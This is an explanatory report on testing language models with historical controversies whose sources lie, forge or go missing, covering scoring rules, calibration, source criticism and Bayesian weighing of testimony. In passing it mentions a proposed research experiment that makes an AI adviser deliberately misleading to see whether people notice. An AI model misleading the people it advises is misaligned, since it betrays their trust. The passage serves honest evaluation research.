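# Historical controversies with dishonest sources as tests of AI judgement

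## What such a test asks of a model

Historical-controversy tests are a proposed way to evaluate artificial intelligence. A language model (a program, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that learns from huge amounts of text and writes text in reply) receives the surviving record of a disputed event. Some witnesses lied, some documents are propaganda, and some records are gone. The model must state what probably happened and how sure it is. The tests aim to show how far people can trust a model's judgement on questions whose answers nobody can look up.

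In this report, a source is any document, object or statement from which someone infers a claim about the past. Testimony is a source in which a person or an institution states that something happened, or that it didn't. A bloodstained coat is a source but not testimony, while a ministry's denial is both. The dossier is the fixed set of sources that a model receives for one question.

### One item from start to finish

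An invented case shows the format. In March 1934 a grain store burns down in a border town with eleven people inside. The dossier holds five sources. The government's communiqué from the next morning blames smugglers, and a foreign newspaper does the same in nearly the same words. A shopkeeper's letter, dated two days after the fire, describes soldiers rolling fuel drums towards the store at dusk. A garrison lieutenant, writing in exile twenty years later, says his captain ordered the burning, but the lieutenant held a grudge against him over a lost promotion. The garrison's logbook survives, but someone has cut out the pages for that week.

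Each source comes with a provenance note that records who made it, when, and how it reached the archive. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) describes a benchmark, or standard set of test questions, on matching historical names in the Mongol world. One condition attached genuine historical descriptions to the wrong mentions of a name. The paper concludes that provenance has to be part of the test item from the start. Its models were told that the pairing was broken, but a test with dishonest sources needs the harder version, in which the model gets no warning. The paper leaves that version to future work.

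The question must be narrow enough to have a true or false answer, such as whether soldiers of the garrison set the fire on purpose. A second question can be whether they did so on an order from the capital.

A good answer might give the first claim a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.45, then assess each source. The communiqué comes from a party with a motive to lie. The newspaper adds almost nothing because its report probably derives from the communiqué, and two reports are independent only if neither derives from the other and they don't share an origin. The shopkeeper wrote early and had no obvious stake. The lieutenant was in a position to know but was also inclined to accuse. The answer would then list the missing evidence: the cut pages, the fuel depot's ledger, and any telegrams between the garrison and the capital. Finally, it would describe what evidence would change the conclusion.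 For example, proof that the shopkeeper's letter is a later forgery might lower the first claim's probability from 0.8 to 0.5.

Examiners need an answer key to score this, with the correct answer and the evidence for it. Suppose the ministry's archive opens sixty years later and contains a telegram ordering the soldiers to burn the store, along with the captain's report that they had done so. Both claims are true. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for true and 0 for false, so lower is better. The 0.8 scores 0.04 and the 0.45 scores about 0.30. A model that had believed the communiqué and given the first claim 0.1 would score 0.81.

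If a model believes a claim with probability *p* but states *q*, its expected penalty under this rule is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). Only the first term depends on *q*, and it is zero when *q* equals *p*, so overstating or understating its confidence raises the model's expected penalty. Statisticians call any rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

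A single item can't show whether a model's probabilities are reliable in general, so examiners look at calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the claims turn out true. *WOLF* (2025), which has models play the party game Werewolf and catch one another lying, gives the standard example that when a well-calibrated player holds a suspicion of 0.6, the other player should turn out to be deceiving about 60% of the time. Measuring calibration takes many items. If a perfectly calibrated model assigns 0.8 to each of ten unrelated claims, exactly six of the claims will still turn out true about 9% of the time, and all ten about 11% of the time, so a ten-item test could make the same model look overconfident or underconfident. Calibration is also not enough by itself, because a model that always says 0.5 is perfectly calibrated on a test where half the claims are true, even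 though it doesn't distinguish true claims from false ones.

The numbers also don't show the model's reasoning. A model could arrive at 0.8 on the grain store simply by discounting every government's claims. To catch that, examiners need a rubric, a list of criteria for marking the written answer. One criterion here would be whether the answer mentions that the newspaper probably copied the communiqué.

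### Which questions can have an answer key

Later evidence settles some disputes, so questions about them can have a full answer key. For almost half a century, the Soviet government blamed Germany for the 1940 shooting of thousands of Polish prisoners in and around the Katyn forest. In 1990 it admitted that its own secret police had killed them.

Some factual questions are still in dispute. *Blind Men and the Elephant*, a dataset of questions with conflicting recorded answers, lists both 50 million and 20 million as the worldwide death toll of the 1918 influenza. Its preferred answer is that the accounts conflict. There is a true number, so one estimate is closer than the other, but nobody can calculate the penalty without knowing that number.

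The philosopher Aviezer Tucker's *Historiographic Opinion* (2009) calls such claims "opinion", meaning historical hypotheses that the evidence confirms no better than a rival that contradicts them. Evidence too thin to single out one hypothesis can still rule out most of the others, as Tucker argues in a passage quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his book *Our Knowledge of the Past*. A disputed fact can therefore have a partial answer key. Examiners could mark a model down for putting the influenza toll at 200,000, or for stating 50 million as if no one disagreed, but they couldn't reward it for preferring 50 million to 20 million.

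Agreement among historians might substitute for a missing document. On Tucker's account, as described in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a consensus indicates knowledge only if the group is large, its members have different backgrounds, and nobody has coerced them. The last condition matters a great deal for this kind of test because a state that issues a false communiqué may also pay the historians.

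Test-makers have mostly avoided disputed facts. In *Can LLMs Act as Historians?*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 400 questions on the Chinese imperial examinations and discarded any that were too contested for stable marking criteria. Where they kept an unsettled issue, the reference answer follows the mainstream view and lists the others. Discarding contested questions is a sensible way to get reliable marks, but it removes many of the questions on which a model's judgement would be most worth knowing.

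Questions of interpretation or blame can't have an answer key. No telegram could settle whether the captain was more to blame than the ministers who sent him, because the answer depends on values as well as facts. Examiners can still grade the reasoning. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, faced the same problem with philosophy and AI risk, where no one can verify the conclusions. They collected 1,461 arguments against 560 short position texts, had researchers rate the arguments, and measured how closely models' ratings matched. They estimate that even an ideal judge would score about 85 out of 100, because the human ratings are noisy.

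Such tests also check whether a model's probabilities are consistent. The probability of A must be at least as high as the probability of A and B together. In the grain-store case, a model that gives 0.45 to soldiers setting the fire on orders from the capital is inconsistent if it gives only 0.4 to soldiers setting it at all. Examiners can run this check as easily on a disputed fact as on a settled one, because it needs no answer key. However, a model can pass the check and still be wrong about what happened.

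Fact and judgement are harder to separate than this sorting suggests. Tucker sharply separates historical knowledge from interpretation, but the reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that holding the two "totally distinct" is as much a mistake as merging them. A test question such as "Did the government murder eleven people?" combines claims about who lit the fire, who gave the order and what they intended with a moral verdict. The practical remedy is to split such a question until the factual parts stand alone, though choosing which parts to ask about is itself a judgement.

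### Where the idea comes from

In January 2024 Lukas Finnveden published *Project ideas* with Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. *Project ideas* lists ways to use AI to help people reach correct beliefs. Finnveden starts from the premise that experimenters can control what an AI has seen far more easily than what a person has seen. They can keep a set of questions out of a model's training, try different methods of training and prompting, and see which methods lead the model to answer those questions correctly. For subjects with no known answers, such as much of philosophy, he proposes finding the strategies that work where the truth is known and then applying them to these subjects.

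His examples come from forecasting and philosophy, and a dossier of dishonest sources extends the same plan. Researchers would use settled controversies to find out what works, then apply it to open ones.

Forethought's August 2024 follow-up, *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?*, explains the second step. Forecasts for the next year or so can be checked soon enough to serve as a "lab", where researchers learn which kinds of argument tend to lead to accurate answers. They can then apply those lessons to forecasts decades out, which nobody can check in time. Finnveden also wanted "past-casting", in which a model with no knowledge of recent events predicts them, and he imagined competent models trained without data from the last 3, 30 or even 300 years.

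Parts of such a test now exist. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents a time-locked model, trained only on text from before a chosen date, and checks it for leaks with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. *Hindcast* (2026) replays old prediction markets, where people bet on future events. The model sees only Reddit posts from before a chosen moment, gives a probability, and is scored against the market's probability at that moment. Access to the posts improved forecasts when people had already been discussing what later decided the event, but made them worse when the posts held only speculation. A dossier of rumours may therefore lead a model to a worse judgement than no evidence would.

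Such a test also derives from Forethought's *Design Sketches* (December 2025), which proposes "epistemic virtue evals" to test whether a model has the habits of an honest reasoner. These would measure calibration using proper scoring rules across many domains and levels of ambiguity, and would test clarity by penalising hedging that hides what the model is committed to. They would also include "flip tests", which change only the organisation or ideology attached to a position. In the grain store case, a flip test would swap the names of the two neighbouring countries. If the model's 0.8 then changed, the model would have been judging the country rather than the evidence.

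Forethought describes one tool that records how often a speaker has been right, and a separate tool that traces a claim to its origin and detects sources that cite one another in a circle. The dossier test would combine these functions in a single task.

No published evaluation that does the whole task has come to light. The nearest ones each do a part:

- *epistemic-bench*, a small open prototype, measures much the same virtues as Forethought's list, but with stand-alone questions such as the year in which Constantinople fell.
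- *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) varies a source's track record (seven of eight earlier reports correct, or four of eight), the quality of its present evidence and its independence, in artificial scenarios.
- Moharir, Arya and Kembhavi (2026), in *RECON*, use long invented case files with conflicting accounts. Models may decline to answer, but they don't state probabilities.
- *WORTH Benchmark* (2026) surveys tests built on detective novels and courtroom video games, where the liars are fictional and an author has planted the clues.

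### Why use history, and the doubt about transfer

Invented cases are easier to make and come with certain answers. Moharir and colleagues point out another advantage. A program sets which fact supports which conclusion before anyone writes the story, so they can tell whether a model failed to find the evidence or failed to reason from it. Real documents don't allow this, because nobody knows how the facts and conclusions in them truly depend on one another.

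Historical sources contain lies that people told for a purpose, often with skill and with a lot at stake, to an audience that knew the circumstances. A test-writer who plants a falsehood has to make it discoverable, and a model may learn to spot the planting. Gaps in real records also differ from invented ones. A file may be missing because it burned in a fire, a minister removed it to protect himself, or a clerk needed the shelf space, and the model has to consider which. Sometimes an archive is later opened, and its records provide an answer that the test-writer didn't make up.

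The main doubt is whether skill on old disputes would carry over to current ones. No direct test of this has come to light either, and controversies with a full answer key are not a fair sample. They are the ones where the truth came out because a regime fell or a participant confessed, and in many of them the official story was false. A model that learned from such cases to disbelieve official denials would score well on them but fail on a live dispute in which the government was telling the truth. Test-makers could reduce this bias by including plenty of cases where the official account held up.

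Doing well on one kind of history question also seems to be a poor predictor of doing well on another. *Benchmarking as Source Criticism* (Hutchinson, 2026) compared five benchmarks and found that scores fell sharply as the tests moved from material that models had probably met in training to material they hadn't, from Western to global history, and from multiple choice to open-ended answers. The benchmarks differ in many ways at once, so the comparison can't isolate a cause. *Lost in Historical Time?* (2026) found similar unevenness within a single exam, the Polish school-leaving paper in history. Every model placed at or above the 94th centile of human candidates, but the models scored lowest on questions that needed culturally specific reasoning about the communist period.

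Present-day liars may also adapt. The propagandists of 1934 wrote for newspaper readers, but a propagandist today can test a story on a language model and revise it until the model rates it as true. Finnveden suggests a similar experiment, in which a hostile team makes an AI adviser as subtly misleading as it can and researchers see whether the people taking its advice notice.

He also requires that people be able to read and understand any lesson that comes out of the lab, which bears directly on whether the lesson transfers. "Arguments from analogy tend to work badly" would qualify, but a 100,000-word prompt that works for reasons no human can follow would not. By that standard, a habit of checking whether the second witness copied the first has a fair chance of transferring from 1934 to a current war, while skill at recognising the style of interwar communiqués has very little chance.

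Researchers could measure some of this now by developing a method on disputes from one country or period and testing it on another. The last step, from the past to the present, is harder to check. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* describes how developers with no known answers to test against could build a powerful tool that steers people away from the truth and fail to notice. Current disputes sometimes get settled, so examiners could record a model's probabilities on them today and score them when the evidence comes out, though some may take as long as Katyn did.

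## How historians judge biased, forged and missing sources

Source criticism is the set of procedures historians use to judge where a source comes from and how far to believe it. One step is asking whether one witness copied another. Historians depend on these procedures because they can't observe the past themselves. The French historian Marc Bloch (1914), in *Critica storica e critica della testimonianza*, told a school audience that he described battles he hadn't attended and people he had never seen. Like every historian, he knew of them only through other people's accounts.

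In their classic handbook, *Introduction to the Study of History*, the Sorbonne historians Langlois and Seignobos (1904) argue that a historian should doubt every statement until there is a specific reason to believe it, rather than waiting for two documents to conflict. They also object to dividing authors into good and bad ones, because an author may lie in one statement and tell the truth in the next, even within a single document. A record of a sale, for instance, gives a date, a place, a buyer, a seller and a price, and the historian has to judge each separately.

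### Where a document comes from

Historians first establish a document's author, date and place of origin. The name on a document doesn't prove who wrote it, as Langlois and Seignobos show with Vrain-Lucas, who offered a collector forged letters signed by Cleopatra and Mary Magdalene. To check a claimed origin, historians examine the handwriting, the language, the stock phrases of the office that supposedly issued the text, and the events it mentions. A poem that survives in an eleventh-century manuscript can't be by Saint Bonaventure, who was born in 1221. Events also help date a text, since its author probably wrote after the latest event he knows about and before the next one he would have mentioned.

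Historians then look for traces of the source in other records. If nobody quoted an early medieval charter before the seventeenth century, and the only scholar who ever saw it was a convicted fraud, it is probably modern.

The best-known forgery is the Donation of Constantine, a decree in which the fourth-century Roman emperor supposedly gave Pope Sylvester supremacy over the other patriarchs and rule over vast parts of the empire. A forger probably wrote it in the eighth century. HistoryLab's *Discourse on the Forgery of the Alleged Donation of Constantine*, a teaching page, credits the churchman Nicholas of Cusa with noticing that the decree didn't fit other documents, and the Italian scholar Lorenzo Valla with exposing the fraud around 1440. In *The Treatise of Lorenzo Valla on the Donation of Constantine* (English edition, 1922), Valla points out that Constantine consults his "satraps",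 a title for Persian governors that Roman emperors didn't give their own officials. He also objects that the decree ranks Constantinople among the great Christian sees before any city had that name, and that there was no record of a pope governing the provinces Sylvester had supposedly received.

A model that reads typed text can't inspect ink or paper, so the provenance note would have to include examiners' findings about them. Impossible facts survive transcription, as do words that are wrong for the period, unless a translator replaces them. In the grain-store case, the shopkeeper's letter of March 1934 could not be genuine if it described someone as a minister who only took office in May.

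Historians can also be too suspicious. Langlois and Seignobos think the scholar Père Hardouin, who attributed the works of Vergil and Horace to medieval monks, was as ridiculous as the victim of the forger Vrain-Lucas.

### Which accounts copy which

Historians can detect copying because people who work separately don't make the same mistakes in the same places. Langlois and Seignobos compare the historian to an examiner with two suspiciously similar papers from candidates who sat side by side. To find out who copied, the examiner looks for a mistake in one paper that makes sense only as a misreading of something odd in the other. Historians use the same method to draw up family trees of documents. If three chroniclers describe an event and two of them copied the third, historians count one report of the event, however many manuscripts contain it.

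Two witnesses to a complicated event will notice different things and describe them in a different order, so accounts that match in every detail probably come from the same source. Accounts that differ in most respects but agree on a few points are much better evidence for those points.

Accounts by different people can also lack independence, because the witnesses can share an interest, a prejudice or a source of pressure. Ten soldiers from the grain-store garrison might each write a report and all protect the captain. Langlois and Seignobos therefore count accounts as certainly independent only when their authors belonged to different groups and worked under different conditions. They do not treat agreement as conclusive until somebody has shown that the accounts are independent.

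Splitting the difference between contradictory accounts is a tempting mistake. Langlois and Seignobos point out that if one witness says two and two make four and another says they make five, the answer isn't four and a half. A model makes much the same mistake when it averages a government's death toll with an opposition newspaper's. It should examine how each side arrived at its figure.

### What the author knew and wanted

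An honest author can still be wrong, so historians ask how he could have known what he states. A junior official would not have been in the room for secret talks, and a soldier in the middle of a battle is too busy to observe it. A witness under questioning tends to answer in the questioner's terms. Langlois and Seignobos care most about when the author wrote, because memories blur together, and they especially distrust memoirs, even when the author was present. Much apparent eyewitness testimony is also second-hand, such as a general's account of his own battle, which largely repeats what his officers told him.

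Historians next ask why an author might have lied. People lie for practical advantage, to look important, to help their friends, to avoid shocking their readers, or because the story is better that way. They also lie on behalf of a group, and since everyone belongs to several groups with conflicting interests, the historian has to work out which one the author was serving. Some falsehoods are just a formality, as when an official whose report has to show that a meeting followed the rules writes that it did, whatever actually happened.

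An author's motive to lie depends on the advantage he thought he would gain, which a modern reader may not recognise as one. Charles IX of France falsely boasted that he had organised the St Bartholomew's Day massacre of Protestants in 1572. A reader who assumes that no king would falsely claim to be a murderer will believe him.

Tone does not help historians judge whether a source is honest, because a practised liar can sound more convinced than an honest witness who is unsure. Precise detail does not prove honesty either, since the author may have invented it.

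Some statements in a document deserve more trust than the rest. They include admissions against interest (reports that damage the author's own cause), claims that his readers could easily have checked, and passing details that he had no reason to falsify. Even a liar has to set his story in a real town with real customs, and Langlois and Seignobos regard these incidental facts as reliable because the author never thought about them.

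Bloch gave unplanned evidence of this kind a larger role. According to *Marc Bloch's philosophy of history* (2020), he doubted that contemporary documents and narratives deserved their privileged position, and pointed to the value of ruins, inscriptions and place names. In the grain-store case, the equivalent would be the fuel depot's ledger. A clerk who recorded that the garrison had drawn six drums on the afternoon of the fire was keeping stock, not writing for historians. His entry could be better evidence than the communiqué and the lieutenant's memoir together, if nobody altered the ledger afterwards.

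### When a gap means something

Historians sometimes argue from silence, concluding that something didn't happen because no document mentions it. Langlois and Seignobos allow this only under narrow conditions. Most events were never recorded and most documents have perished, so a missing record usually proves nothing. Governments suppress their secret acts, and few people write down the complaints of the poor. Historians who forget this and find no peasant grievances in an archive wrongly conclude that life was better in the past.

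If a document doesn't mention a fact, the omission is evidence against that fact when the author would be expected to include it. This applies when the author set out to list every case of a certain kind and must have known them all, or when the fact was too striking to leave out. The Roman historian Tacitus tried to list all the peoples of Germany, so a people missing from his list probably didn't exist then. Gregory of Tours described the life of the Frankish kings at length, and if the Frankish people had held regular assemblies, he could hardly have failed to mention them.

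In *Silencing the Past*, the Haitian anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot (1995) distinguishes four moments at which silences, or gaps in the historical record, arise: when people make sources, when they assemble archives, when they retrieve facts to write a narrative, and when they decide afterwards what mattered. Power operates at each moment, though the same people do not always hold it. Trouillot adds that no single technique will recover what is missing, because every narrative contains a different combination of silences.

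Trouillot's main example is Jean-Baptiste Sans Souci, a former slave who became a colonel in the Haitian Revolution and led guerrilla resistance to the French in 1802. The French commander wrote to Napoleon that he had lost 400 men in one day of the campaign against Sans Souci. Sans Souci forced the French and their local allies to change tactics, until a rival, Henry Christophe, invited him to a meeting and had him killed. Trouillot found that the papers of the next French commander, Rochambeau, contain more than fifty entries about a fairly minor French general named Fressinet, eleven about Christophe, and one about Sans Souci. A reader who measured importance by the number of mentions would rank the three men in reverse order. A language model could make this mistake even without reading the dossier, since the books it learned from draw on the same archives.

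Records can have gaps even when nobody tried to hide anything. Caribbean planters under-reported slave births, even though births affected the size of their workforce and they had no wish to conceal them. Many infants died, so it was simpler to leave a baby out of the register until the child had survived for a while. Trouillot argues that slavery made such bookkeeping possible, but that the omission itself followed from the accounting. A model would be wrong to interpret the missing births as either a cover-up or a low birth rate.

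Archives also hold only a selection of sources, and in a test the examiner makes that selection. The examiner who chose the five sources in the grain-store dossier included no testimony from the dead smugglers' families, and a model might reasonably mention that.

### Genuine documents, dishonestly used

Trouillot calls a story about a massacre a fake rather than fiction if its writer invents archival sources and publishes it as history, because the writer has broken the rules that govern claims to historical truth. A reader can expose such a fake by asking for the documents. A writer who cites real documents but misreports them is harder to catch.

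The British writer David Irving, who argued that Hitler had not ordered the extermination of the Jews, sued the American historian Deborah Lipstadt and Penguin Books for libel over her book *Denying the Holocaust*. In *Trial Judgement*, the judge, Gray, stressed that his job was to evaluate Irving's conduct as a historian in light of the available evidence, not to find what had happened under the Nazis. Examiners do something similar when they use a rubric to mark a model's reasoning instead of scoring its verdict.

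Lipstadt's side hired the Cambridge historian Richard Evans to examine Irving's work. In *David Irving, Hitler and Holocaust Denial*, Evans recalls that he had rejected Irving's thesis about Hitler, as nearly all his colleagues did. But he knew that historians widely assumed Irving's scholarship was acceptable, and that Irving had a reputation for knowing the archives and finding new material in them. Irving's footnotes looked right, and few people had checked them against the sources.

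Evans checked Irving's claims against their sources in a 740-page report, with case studies on single items such as an entry in Joseph Goebbels's diary, a minute by Heinrich Himmler, and the statistics of the dead in the bombing of Dresden. The method is slow but simple. The checker finds the document cited in the footnote, reads all of it, and compares it with what the author reported. One case study concerns the expulsion of Jews from Berlin in 1941. Himmler's telephone log for 30 November 1941 notes that one transport of Jews from Berlin was not to be killed. Irving presented this as evidence that Hitler had forbidden the killing of Jews in general. The note is genuine, so a checker has to read it to discover that it doesn't support the claim. The JC's *Listen to him but remember that he is a liar* reports that Irving also inflated a count of victims fivefold to make Allied actions look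 comparable with Nazi mass murder.

All historians make mistakes, so Evans had to work out whether Irving's were dishonest or merely careless. Langlois and Seignobos describe the Victorian historian James Anthony Froude as a careless writer who constantly got things wrong without meaning to. Errors like that should not all help the same side, but Irving's consistently made Hitler and the Nazis look less guilty and the Allies more guilty. If each careless slip were equally likely to help or hurt Hitler, ten in a row would all help him about once in a thousand times. The court ruled against Irving in April 2000, partly because innocent mistakes would not have favoured one side so consistently.

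Errors that all favour one side don't by themselves prove that someone lied, though, because a sincere believer makes them too. Langlois and Seignobos note that prejudice distorts testimony in the same way as deliberate falsehood. To show intent, a critic also needs evidence that the writer knew better, such as proof that he had read the full text he cut or had repeated a figure after someone had shown him it was false. Irving's expertise counted against him because a man famous for his command of the archives couldn't easily claim to have misunderstood them.

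Lipstadt also accuses Irving of a double standard in her book. In a passage Gray reproduces, she endorses a reviewer's remark that Irving demanded "absolute documentary proof" of German guilt but condemned the Allies on highly circumstantial evidence. Forethought's flip tests would detect the same fault in a model.

### How historians read in practice

In *Historical Problem Solving*, the psychologist Sam Wineburg (1991) studied how historians evaluate sources in practice. He asked eight historians and eight American high-school seniors to think aloud as they examined documents and pictures about the Battle of Lexington, where the fighting of the American Revolution began in April 1775. According to his article for the American Historical Association, the eight texts included eyewitness accounts, diary entries, a deposition, an extract from a textbook and a passage from a novel. Because the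 participants thought aloud, the data show how each person reached a conclusion as well as the conclusion itself.

Wineburg identified three habits in the historians' commentaries. *Understanding Historical Thinking at Historic Sites* (Baron, 2012) defines sourcing as looking first at where a document comes from, and corroboration as comparing documents with one another. The third habit, contextualisation, means placing a document in its time and circumstances. A later summary of Wineburg reports that the historians kept second-guessing themselves and added many qualifications to their conclusions, while the students formed an interpretation quickly and typically never went back to it.

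The students were not weak. They reported doing about two and a half hours of homework a night and reading for pleasure. According to Wineburg, six of the historians had doctorates and two were working towards them, but only four considered themselves specialists in American history. Detailed knowledge of the period is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference. But sixteen people is a small sample, and the historians were older and had far more education of every kind, so the study can't show which part of their training produced the habits. It also can't show whether people with these habits get the facts right more often, because nobody has established who fired first at Lexington. A test built on settled controversies could measure that.

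### Where the rules conflict

The rules can conflict, which makes them harder to automate. In the grain-store case, the communiqué is early but self-serving, while the lieutenant's account is late and resentful but comes from a man in a position to know. The people best placed to know about a crime are often the ones who committed it, so the tests of knowledge and motive will regularly favour different witnesses. Langlois and Seignobos offer no formula for weighing one test against the other.

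Surprising testimony is also hard to judge. Langlois and Seignobos hold that a report has a good chance of being true if it seemed improbable to the person making it, because people don't usually claim to have seen what they didn't expect. They also hold that the more dramatic a story is, the more a historian should suspect it. Both rules can apply to the same startling anecdote. To choose between the rules, the historian needs to know what surprised the author and what his audience enjoyed, which may be impossible to find out for an obscure witness.

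Their conditions for arguing from silence also allow some bad arguments. Births are missing from plantation registers, even though the registers seem to meet the conditions. The planters were trying to list their slaves, knew about the births and had a financial interest in them. A historian has to know how the clerks worked as well as what they set out to record.

Strict distrust of sources can leave very little history. Langlois and Seignobos refuse to assert a fact on the word of a single witness, and would write only that "Thucydides states" it. Yet they accept descriptions of the institutions of the Gauls and the Germans that rest on Caesar and Tacitus alone, because they think such large and obvious facts are hard to get wrong. That exception is sensible, but it shows that their rule is a matter of degree. A model that has to give a probability can't just report that "Thucydides states"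 something, and must estimate how many percentage points a motive to lie or a missing page should change its answer.

Experts in source criticism also break its rules. To show that Froude was inaccurate, Langlois and Seignobos quote his description of Adelaide as a city in a basin with a river winding through it, and object that it stands on high ground and has no river. Adelaide actually lies on a plain below a range of hills, and the River Torrens runs through it. Langlois and Seignobos had trusted a second-hand accusation, which their own book warns against.

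Bias is the clue inexperienced readers are most likely to overuse. Valla wrote while serving Alfonso of Aragon, who was fighting a papal-backed rival for the throne of Naples. *The Power of the Text in Humanist Culture* records that Alfonso got him released when the Inquisition in Naples interrogated him on suspicion of heresy. Valla had as clear a motive as anyone in Italy to attack a papal document, and he was right. His readers didn't need to trust him, because they could look up the word "satraps". Evans, too, was working for one side, in a lawsuit. In 1943 Nazi propagandists publicised the graves at Katyn to divide the Allies, and they correctly blamed the Soviets.

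A motive to lie makes a statement weaker evidence, but it doesn't make the statement false, since a hostile author will use a true accusation if he has one. Motive matters most when the author's word is the only evidence, and much less when he points to something others can check.

### What examiners could look for

Most of these habits leave traces in a written answer or in how a model's probabilities change. An examiner could check whether the model:

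- tests a document's claimed author and date against its language, the events it mentions and its route to the archive, before relying on its contents;
- groups reports by origin before counting them, and gives its evidence for a link, such as a mistake that two accounts share;
- assigns different probabilities to different claims in the same document;
- explains what the author stood to gain from the particular statement in question, given his own circumstances and audience (a remark that "governments often lie" shouldn't earn the mark);
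- makes use of incidental facts in a dishonest source instead of throwing the whole source away;
- asks, for each gap, who would have made the record, whether they had a reason to make it and what could have happened to it since, so that pages cut from a logbook and births left out of a register get different treatment;
- reports documents accurately, including the parts that count against its conclusion. Examiners can follow its citations back as Evans did, and over many dossiers they can see whether its errors lean towards one side;
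- keeps the same standard of proof in a flip test;
- changes its probability when it learns that a key document is a forgery or a copy. A model that lists every possible doubt about the shopkeeper's letter, and then stays at 0.8 after someone proves the letter false, was never using it as evidence.

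## How much a lie, a copy or a gap should change a probability

Source criticism identifies which testimony to distrust, and Bayes' rule determines how much less that testimony should change a probability. Tucker believes historians already reason this way. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he argues that Bayesian probability explains why modern historical research counts as scientific.

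The rule is easiest to apply to odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, or simply 4. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 raises the probability of the claim, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so odds of 4 give a probability of 4/5.

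### Denials, admissions and motives

Suppose a regime is accused of massacring the people of a village, and an investigator starts with a 50% probability that it is guilty. A guilty regime would deny the massacre with probability 0.95, and an innocent one with probability 0.999. The denial therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.95 and lowers the probability of guilt from 50% to 48.7%. The change is small because the regime would almost certainly have denied the massacre whether or not it was guilty.

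A guilty regime makes an admission with a probability of 0.05, and an innocent one with a probability of 0.001. An admission is therefore 50 times as likely from a guilty regime, which raises a 50% probability of guilt to 98%.

A distrusted regime's denial is evidence of guilt only if guilty regimes are more likely than innocent ones to issue that particular denial. This can happen, for instance, when a regime denies a massacre before anyone abroad has heard of the village. If 10% of guilty regimes would make that mistake and 1% of innocent ones would issue such a statement for some other reason, the denial multiplies the odds of guilt by 10.

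The admission's strength as evidence depends almost entirely on the 0.001 probability that an innocent regime would confess. A new government might falsely confess on behalf of the one it overthrew, and Charles IX falsely boasted of organising a massacre. If the probability is 0.01 instead, the ratio drops from 50 to 5 and the probability of guilt from 98% to 83%.

A motive to lie matters because it makes one particular falsehood likely. Richard Price, who published Bayes' work after Bayes died, imagined a witness who reports the winning number in a lottery and is wrong one time in ten. Suppose she announces number 79 in a lottery with 1,000 tickets. Her report raises the probability that 79 won from 0.1% to 90%, because a mistaken witness could have named any of 999 wrong numbers. Laplace considered a witness with an interest in choosing 79. If she has bet on that ticket and names it whenever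 she misreports, the probability that it won is only about 1%.

Her error rate is one in ten in both cases, but the likelihood ratio drops from about 9,000 to 9. A general grade for a witness's honesty is therefore not enough to judge a statement. An officer who reports that no civilians died is saying what every guilty officer would say. If he mentions in passing that it rained at noon, he had no reason to choose that over the many other false things he could have said about the weather.

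### Reports that share an origin

Suppose a refugee, a priest and a foreign consul all report a massacre. Each would report it with probability 0.8 if it happened and 0.2 if it didn't, so each report has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the reports are independent, the ratios multiply to 64, and even odds become a probability of 98.5%. If the priest and the consul only repeated what the refugee told them, they would have done so whether or not she was right. Their reports then have a ratio of 1, and the probability stays at the 80% given by her report alone.

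The investigator often can't tell who copied whom. Suppose there is an even chance that the priest merely repeated the refugee's story. Once she has told it, the probability that he reports the massacre is 0.9 if it happened (0.5 for copying, plus half of 0.8) and 0.6 if it didn't (0.5 plus half of 0.2). His report has a ratio of only 1.5, well below 2.5, the midpoint between 1 for a copy and 4 for an independent report. If the same is true of the consul, the three reports together have a ratio of 9, and the probability of a massacre is 90%.

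Agreement between independent sources can be strong evidence even when each source is poor. Tucker's *From Unreliable Sources*, on how intelligence services judge testimony, gives the example of two informants who can't remember a seven-digit code and are asked to guess. The chance of two random guesses matching is one in ten million. If both informants give the same number, the analyst still has to rule out a shared origin, such as the phone number of a local taxi firm.

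Tucker argues in *Bayesian Epistemology of Testimony and the Analysis of Disinformation* that a belief taken from one testimony can't be more probable than the testimony is reliable, because a single source only passes information on. As a general rule, this conflicts with Bayes' rule because it leaves out what the investigator knew beforehand. If she already thought guilt 90% probable, a report four times as likely if the suspect is guilty as if he is innocent would raise that to 97%.

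Testimony also weakens as people pass it on. If the refugee's story reaches the investigator through a messenger who reverses one message in ten, its ratio falls from 4 to about 2.8.

Charles Babbage, the computing pioneer, argued in 1838 that enough independent witnesses could overcome any initial improbability, provided each told the truth more often than not. Less truthful witnesses can also be enough, as long as each is a little more likely to report the event if it happened than if it didn't. If each is 1.2 times as likely, 76 independent witnesses would make a one-in-a-million event more likely than not.

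Babbage was answering David Hume, who held that a report of a miracle is always more likely to come from a liar or a deluded witness than from a real miracle. *Hume and the Independent Witnesses* defends Hume by arguing that witnesses can lack the necessary independence even if they never colluded. Their reports must be independent assuming the event did not happen, which is a demanding condition. If there was no massacre, 76 villagers might still report one because they all fled the same gunfire and heard the same rumour on the road.

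*The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) distinguishes sources that saw the same evidence, sources that conferred, and sources with similar training or background. All three kinds of dependence can produce the same agreement, but each requires a different calculation. People tend to overlook the redundancy when sources share evidence, and seem to judge shared backgrounds more accurately. They also fail to see that a dependent source is sometimes more informative than an independent one.

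The standard tool for such calculations is a Bayesian network, a diagram of which facts and reports influence which others. Pilditch and colleagues argue that these networks work for a handful of sources but can't represent sources who also talk to one another, even with unlimited computing power. So a dossier full of village rumour has no exact correct ratio, and examiners should accept a range of answers.

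### Missing records and silent ones

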